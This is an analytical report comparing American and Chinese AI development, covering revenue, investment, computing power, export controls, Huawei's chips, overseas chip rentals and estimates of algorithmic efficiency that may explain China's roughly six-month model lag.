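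The table below adds Rhodium Group's estimates, as reported by China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and 凤凰网. Annualized revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, mostly inference for these companies.

| Developer | Annualized revenue, mid-2026 | Company value as a multiple of revenue | Gross margin |
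|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | no figure |
| ByteDance (AI only) | $4 billion | no figure | no figure |
| Alibaba (AI only) | $2.4 billion | no figure | no figure |
| Z.ai | $1.6–1.8 billion | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | 50 | no figure |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | no figure | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | 163 | 45% |

The ratio of ten to one is probably a little too high. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price, whereas OpenAI books only its own cut of such sales (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access to other businesses and leave out whatever AI adds to the companies' advertising and shopping revenue.

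Even so, American spending looks more proportionate when results are measured by revenue instead of Arena scores. American revenue is about 10 times China's, and a reasonable estimate is that American spending in 2025 was 8 or 10 times China's. The spending gap is smaller for the data centers now being built. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* expects Chinese AI capital expenditure to double to $139 billion in 2026, against about $800 billion in the United States, or roughly 6 to 1. By that measure, the United States earns more per dollar than China.

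Part of the revenue gap comes from higher American prices. Running one standard set of tests in May 2026 cost $4,811 on Claude, $1,071 on DeepSeek and $948 on Kimi, according to CNBC figures reposted by the website PixelMind AI. The article does not identify the model versions, so the fivefold difference is only a rough guide. Consumers also pay less for Chinese products. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

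Prices in China have since moved in both directions. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that leading developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licenses. In November, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) described cuts of as much as 99% over the previous six months, but also at least one lab that had decided to charge frontier prices. The competition has had only a modest effect on American companies so far. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion.

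### Wide use without much revenue

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models carried more than 60% of its traffic, while the American share had fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year. By mid-July, Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through the platform.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, however. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 3 trillion tokens a day. Google's Gemini alone handled 14 trillion a day for developers in late 2025. Users of a routing service are also the most likely to switch models to save money, whereas a large company with a contract for Claude has no reason to go through OpenRouter. Token share also differs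 from spending share. If Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token, 60% of the traffic against an American 30% would bring in only about 29% of the two countries' combined revenue.

China's domestic market is far larger. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, quotes the head of China's National Data Administration as putting the use of Chinese models at about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. SUFE could trace only a small part of that total to known platforms, so the total is hard to compare with companies' own published figures.

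The evidence on downloads of open-weight models is thinner. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American models for 15.8% between August 2024 and August 2025, and attributes the figures to Stanford HAI. These figures are secondhand and more than a year old. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated test may download the same model every day.

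Publishing a model's weights spreads it quickly but gives much of the revenue to other companies. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights the same day. Within a day 12 other companies were offering the model, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use grew by 17%. 张 recounts this from an Epoch AI report and adds that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

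Moonshot has tried to keep more of the money its models earn. Its license for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from K3. If that works, the popularity of Chinese models will start to add to Chinese revenue, but it is unclear whether courts would enforce such a license.

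### Does revenue matter more than the score?

There is a good case that revenue shows a model's usefulness better than Arena votes do, because voting is free, while a company that pays for Claude could have chosen a cheaper model. You and Bye treat the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as a measure of how useful AI has become, and point out that revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. On this view, a six-month lead may be worth a great deal. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, describes customers who give most of their work to cheap Chinese models and send only the hardest part to OpenAI or Anthropic. If customers will pay far more for that part, a modest advantage in ability can produce a very large one in sales.

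But revenue also depends on factors unrelated to a model's ability. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, and many Western companies would hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese supplier. American businesses are also used to paying for software subscriptions, whereas Chinese consumers expect apps to be free. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but ByteDance's AI revenue is not comparable to OpenAI's. Neither the tenfold lead in revenue nor the narrow 39-point lead on Arena therefore proves how large the American lead in quality is.

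### Doubts about the returns

Despite high revenue, shareholders had become nervous by the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers, so the fall did not reflect doubts about the business alone.

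The worry about financing has a clear basis. Rhodium Group found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had $191 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, in all of 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They took on $163 billion in net new debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. A company can't spend nearly all its cash on data centers for many years unless they start to pay for themselves.

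Growth is also slowing at the company with the highest AI revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing power and that the loss also included $2 billion of non-cash costs for matching employees' donations. Revenue is still growing very fast, but Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or 13 times its current annual revenue, mostly for computing power and infrastructure.

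A loss of investor confidence would also affect Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow in the first half of 2026, and investors value Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek at higher multiples of revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Rhodium Group thinks further expansion in China depends on the stock market, because Chinese AI companies rely on share sales and bank loans and have hardly begun to issue bonds.

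For now, companies are still asking investors for very large sums. Twelve days after the November fall, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $58 billion to $64 billion, about five times all the private investment that the AI Index recorded for China in 2025.

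## Convert the money into computing power

At the end of 2025, American companies had access to roughly six times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies. That ratio is a little below the 8 or 10 to 1 in total spending and far below the 23 to 1 in private investment.

Computing power is a better measure of effort than money because developers train models on chips, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing power in the two countries. It also avoids counting investors' money twice when a cloud company spends it on chips. But it doesn't measure the quality of the researchers, and it counts a chip used to select advertisements as much as one used to train a frontier model. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay for Epoch AI, Josh You (2026) argues that most AI computing power does not go to frontier developers.

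### H100-equivalents

The usual unit is one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022 and can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion, which divides another chip's peak speed by the H100's. For example, 100,000 chips that are half as fast as an H100 count as 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Chip companies do not publish complete sales counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Stanford HAI used these estimates for its world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That total is probably too low. The estimates show the world adding 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth. Such a sharp drop is unlikely during a boom, so the fourth-quarter data were probably incomplete. If the fourth quarter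 matched the third, the total was about 20 million, the figure given by You (May 2026).

The Index's figure of 29.6 gigawatts for the world's AI data centers comes from the same chip estimates, so it is not an independent check on the number of chips. The chips' rated power adds up to 11.8 gigawatts, and a multiplier of about 2.5 allows for cooling, networking and other equipment.

H100-equivalents also don't measure memory or the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

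### Why the data center count is no help

The Index lists 5,427 data centers in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. Stanford HAI warns in the chapter that this count, which comes from Cloudscene, doesn't reflect size, computing capacity or use, but the chapter's highlights introduce it with "The United States leads in AI data centers". Epoch AI uses the term "AI data center" only for sites with hardware specialized for AI. Most of the 5,427 probably store files, host websites or run ordinary business software.

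Two sites show how much size matters. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. About 11 sites the size of Colossus 2 could hold all the AI computing power the United States had at the end of 2025.

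By this count, China also has fewer data centers than Germany (529) or the United Kingdom (523), but it has much more AI computing power than either.

### Each country's share of the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the best recent estimate of national shares, based on customs records and data on domestic production. It reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Applied to the Index's totals, these shares give the United States 12.3 million H100-equivalents and 21 gigawatts, and China 1.7 million and 3 gigawatts.

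Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. The low and high estimates would put the total at about 1.6 million and 2.9 million, or 8% and 15% of a world total of 20 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

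Estimates based on chip ownership are similar. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to put China's share at around 11%, measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This includes chips in their data centers abroad but excludes those of other American owners, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave.

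An older estimate puts China's share higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the performance of large AI clusters to the United States and 15% to China, a ratio of 5 to 1. But its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that its figures for China are lower bounds because China discloses so little. The customs-based shares are therefore a better starting point.

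### What individual models took to train

The gap between individual training runs can be far larger than the gap between countries. For a language model, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 covers two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

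DeepSeek published the formula's inputs for DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That estimate is consistent with the 2.8 million hours of chip time DeepSeek reported. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done about three times as many calculations in those hours, and using a third of the peak is plausible for a large training run.

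| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | July 2025 | about 500 | Epoch AI's inference |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States | July 2024 | 38 | Meta's own report |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | United States | March 2023 | about 21 | Epoch AI's inference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | Formula, from published figures |
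| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | China | July 2025 | 3.0 | Formula, from published figures |

Grok 4 and Kimi K2 came out in the same month, and Grok 4 took well over 100 times as much computing to train. The pair is an extreme case because xAI had built one of the world's largest clusters and Moonshot was a fairly small company. Alibaba probably used more computing than Moonshot. It trained Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, but did not disclose how many parameters the model uses per token. If the model uses 5–10% of them, training took 11 to 22 × 10²⁴ calculations, about as many as GPT-4.

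The computing figures for American models are mostly guesswork. Stanford HAI says these models appear to use the most computing power, but nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because their developers have not reported it. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, or infers the compute from the model's test results. The second method is a poor way to study how much compute a given test result requires, because it already assumes a relationship between the two.

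Stanford HAI's emissions estimates point in the same direction. Training Grok 4 produced about 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and training DeepSeek-V3 about 597, a ratio of 122 to 1. Emissions also depend on how efficient the chips are and how clean the electricity is, and the DeepSeek figure looks low. If its chips drew their rated 700 watts for all 2.8 million chip-hours, they used almost 2 gigawatt-hours. On China's coal-heavy grid, that means about 1,000 tons, not counting cooling. The true ratio could be half as large or less, which is still very large.

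### How the export controls changed

China has fewer chips partly because the United States limits what it can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, so Nvidia offered the much slower H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. As a result, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

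The policy loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licenses to export the Nvidia H200, a stronger chip than the H20. The conditions are strict. An exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what goes to American customers, and must describe how the buyer checks its own customers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

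The effect depends on how many chips arrive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million would also exceed all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI still put China's share at about 10% in late October 2026, which makes deliveries on that scale unlikely.

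### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its chips are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies' current products and expected output.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Current chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
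| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. The B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT, although Epoch AI assumed the Huawei price. The two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more than calculation speed when a model is writing an answer. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive for some kinds of inference than for training.

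A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production. This memory is made of stacked chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and processors from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of the chips Huawei is making this year use slower memory instead, and Chinese suppliers can provide enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese suppliers alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

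Huawei is secretive about its output, but even the high end of Epoch AI's estimated range puts it at 6% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Huawei's system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy.

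Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable lab, Z.ai, whose published training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. At least 40% of top models came with no information about hardware, so other labs may have used Ascend chips without disclosing it. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If true, large-scale training on domestic chips is possible, though probably slower and more expensive than on Nvidia's.

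### Electricity

China has much more electricity to spare. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Much of the Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum on average. Even so, the capacity China added in 2024 was more than 14 times what all the world's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025.

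Cheap power helps less than it might seem, because chips cost far more than electricity. The computing equipment at Horinger draws 170 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American factories pay, running it nonstop for a year costs about $120 million. Halving the electricity price would save about $60 million a year. The site cost $6.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year if it lasts five years, so the saving would equal about 5% of that yearly cost.

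Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while the Index's world average is 1.7 kilowatts including cooling. The chips' lower efficiency therefore offsets some of China's advantage in electricity.

Plentiful power helps more with speed, since a company can't use its chips without a grid connection. The unsigned web page *US vs China* argues that a shortage of power limits American growth in a way it doesn't limit Chinese growth. For now, China is held back more by its shortage of chips, but its advantage in power could narrow the gap later if it gets them. *Europe 2031* assumes that China's share of world AI computing power will rise to about 15% by 2031.

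### Renting chips abroad

Counts of chips by country leave out an important source of Chinese computing power, which is chips rented abroad. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In its study of smuggling, Epoch AI wrote that such rentals were generally permitted at the time if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

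Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad depended on who owned the chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS repeated this in May 2026. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

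A count by location assigns those chips to Malaysia, and a count by ownership assigns them to whoever bought them. Neither count assigns them to China, although Alibaba may be using them to train models. American companies also use chips abroad, so counting only the chips inside the United States understates what American developers can use.

Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only bounds on actual use. The lower bound is the rentals that companies or the press have disclosed, and the upper bound is all the capacity available for commercial rent.

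### The rule of November 2026

The United States now requires a license for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and its licensing requirements took effect on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

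ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify who uses their chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licenses. The effect will depend on how many licenses the government grants and how well it can check who is really behind a rental.

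Chinese developers seem to expect serious delays if they lose access to overseas computing power. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times that it normally leaves six months between major releases, and that losing this access entirely could stretch the interval to a year or more. If the time between releases depends mainly on computing power, about half of Moonshot's must be abroad. This is a loose inference from anonymous sources, but it suggests that counting only the chips inside China can miss a large part of the computing power a leading developer uses.

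Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the new restrictions could delay the release until early 2027 or later, although it was already late for other reasons. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size.

Rental prices also fell. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. Chinese customers leaving the market may be one cause. Data centers in Asia were already looking for American clients to replace them. But technology shares fell sharply in the same month, so demand may have weakened for other reasons.

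### The ratio of computing power

Epoch AI's figures leave about 18% of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China. The ratio between the two countries depends on who uses that 18% and on how well Chinese-made chips work in practice. The table shows the ratio under several assumptions about both.

| Assumption | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country uses only the chips on its own soil | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
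| American companies also use half of the chips elsewhere, and Chinese companies a quarter | 81% | 14.5% | 6 to 1 |
| American companies also use a quarter of the chips elsewhere, and Chinese companies half | 76.5% | 19% | 4 to 1 |
| Each country uses its own chips, but half of China's deliver only two thirds of their rated speed | 72% | 8.3% | 9 to 1 |

The third row probably overstates China's computing power, since Europe, Japan and the Gulf states use many of the chips themselves. A ratio of about 6 to 1 is a reasonable working estimate for the end of 2025, within a range of 4 to 9. The ratio may have risen in 2026, because Huawei's output for the year is under 4% of Nvidia's.

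The working figure for total spending was 8 to 1 or 10 to 1, which overlaps with the range for computing power, so the difference between the two may not be real. Chinese companies get fewer calculations per dollar from Huawei chips, which should make the computing gap wider than the spending gap. Rentals may explain why it isn't. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gains computing power but records the rent as a running cost, so the money doesn't appear in private investment or Chinese capital expenditure.

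The gap in computing power can also be measured in months, like the gap between models. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States passed two million in the spring of 2024, about 20 months earlier, if it already had 72% of the world total at that time. Counting chips abroad, as in the second row of the table, shortens the gap to about 18 months. The early data are incomplete, so either figure could be off by several months. The best public Chinese models, however, were only about half a year behind.

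## Test whether efficiency explains the narrow gap

China had about a sixth of the computing power of the United States at the end of 2025, yet its best public models were only about half a year behind. Ordinary technical progress can account for most of this. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year while Chinese companies' own supply grows, so they can soon build what American companies could build a few months earlier, even without being more efficient. Under mid-range assumptions, a factor of about 1.6 to 3 in computing power remains unexplained, and the savings from following a leader could account for it.

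### Why six times the computing buys a modest lead

The basic measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token of a text badly. Loss falls as a power of training compute:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is a constant, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly the avoidable error falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models and cites other studies with values between 0.092 and 0.154.

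Suppose the exponent is 0.1 and a model's avoidable error is 1.00. Training with ten times the compute lowers the error to 0.79, a hundred times to 0.63, and a thousand times to 0.50. The first tenfold increase removes 0.21 and the third only 0.13, although the third requires a hundred times as much additional compute. A developer with six times its rival's compute gets an avoidable error 16% lower than the rival's, or 24% lower if the exponent is 0.154.

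Users care about what a model can do, which is only loosely related to loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in test results. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models that share the same recipe, capability rose by about 0.39 units with each tenfold increase in compute, a little over a third of the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate comes from only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the gain varied almost twofold between generations.

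### How fast the requirements fall

Researchers call the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, because better training data also contributes. The most widely used estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train one year would take 3 × 10²⁴ the next and 1 × 10²⁴ the year after.

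Newer estimates range from less than twofold to about tenfold a year. The lowest comes from an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It used a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. This is probably too low for frontier models, because the experiment left out reinforcement learning and some improvements only pay off in larger models.

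Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study gives about sixfold a year by one method, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and ninefold by another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that reviews this literature, estimates tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. Its writer says this guess could change from day to day.

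Agreement between estimates adds little confidence either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year measure different things, since two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models. Threefold is still a reasonable working figure. It falls within the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though that range also rests on a single study from 2024.

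### The lag that a smaller budget implies

Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability with compute *C*, and a follower has only *C*/*k*. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years it is *C* divided by *g* to the power *t*. The follower catches up with the leader's old level when it can meet that requirement:

$$\frac{C}{g^{t}} = \frac{C}{k} \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

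If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years (about 25 months), to match the leader's current capability. With a twenty-third of the compute, it needs about 34 months. The average lag measured between 2023 and 2025 was seven months, which corresponds to a 1.9-fold compute deficit. China's actual deficit was about sixfold, so this calculation leaves a factor of three unexplained.

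The 23-to-1 ratio is in dollars, and a dollar also buys more computing each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. Including this improvement shortens the 34 months to 28, still four times the measured lag. Chinese buyers may not get the full improvement, because export controls keep the newest chips from them.

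However, the formula assumes that the follower's budget never grows. In fact the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If both countries' budgets grow by a factor *h* each year, the follower gains from falling requirements and from its own new chips at once:

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

The table gives the expected lag in months for several estimates of *g*. The last three columns assume that both budgets grow 3.3-fold a year.

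| Yearly fall in compute needed | 6-fold deficit, fixed budget | 10-fold, fixed | 23-fold, fixed | 6-fold, growing budgets | 10-fold, growing | 23-fold, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 48 | 61 | 83 | 13 | 17 | 23 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 29 | 37 | 51 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| 3-fold (working figure) | 20 | 25 | 34 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 12 | 15 | 21 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
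| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 9 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

With growing budgets and requirements that fall threefold a year (the working figure), a sixfold deficit implies a lag of nine months instead of 20, which is not far from the six or seven months that the tests show. If requirements fall sixfold a year, the remaining difference disappears.

Ho and colleagues' scale allows a check that doesn't depend on *g*. A sixfold advantage in compute adds about 0.30 units, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the advantage equals about six and a half months of progress. The lowest and highest of their three estimates for Llama give a range of five to eight months. I would not rely on the exact agreement with the measured lag, but these figures make it hard to argue that half a year is surprisingly short.

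Individual developers' budgets may have grown more slowly than the national total. Applying the usual formula for training compute to DeepSeek's published figures gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro sixteen months later, an increase of about 2.3-fold a year. With that growth rate, a sixfold deficit implies a lag of 11 months. The deficit may also be more than sixfold for the relevant companies, since the investor-funded American labs had research budgets at least ten times those of Z.ai and MiniMax.

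With requirements falling threefold and budgets growing 3.3-fold a year, a lag of six or seven months corresponds to a 3.1- to 3.8-fold deficit. If the true deficit is six- to tenfold, Chinese developers must have made up a further factor of about 1.6 to 3 in some other way.

### What Chinese developers changed

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI describe their methods in unusual detail. Both build mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. In each layer of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a token goes to six of 384 experts and to one additional expert that handles every token.

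| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 32 trillion | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 33 trillion | 9.7 |
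| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | no figure | no figure |

Using every parameter for every token would have multiplied V4 Pro's training compute by 33. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also perform better. Based on other researchers' work, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that using only some parameters for each token cuts the compute needed for the same performance by about half.

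Another saving comes from attention, the part of a model that uses information from earlier tokens. The model keeps a record of each token, and a long text can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3 compressed these records. In V4, some layers also merge every four tokens into one record and read only the 1,024 most relevant records, while others merge every 128 tokens and read all the results. These changes save much less on short questions than on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that with a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the calculations per token and 10% of the memory that V3.2 needed.

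Both companies also use less precise numbers, which take less memory and which chips can often multiply faster. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers when 16 bits were usual. In the later stages of training, V4 and K3 store their experts' weights in 4 bits. On current chips this saves V4 memory but no calculation time, though DeepSeek expects it to make future chips up to a third more efficient.

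The largest gain probably came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct ones. DeepSeek's method generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average, which avoids training a second large model to judge them. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 R1 paper that this training alone raised a model's score on a school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training improved early reasoning models on some tests as much as ten times the training compute would have. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all.

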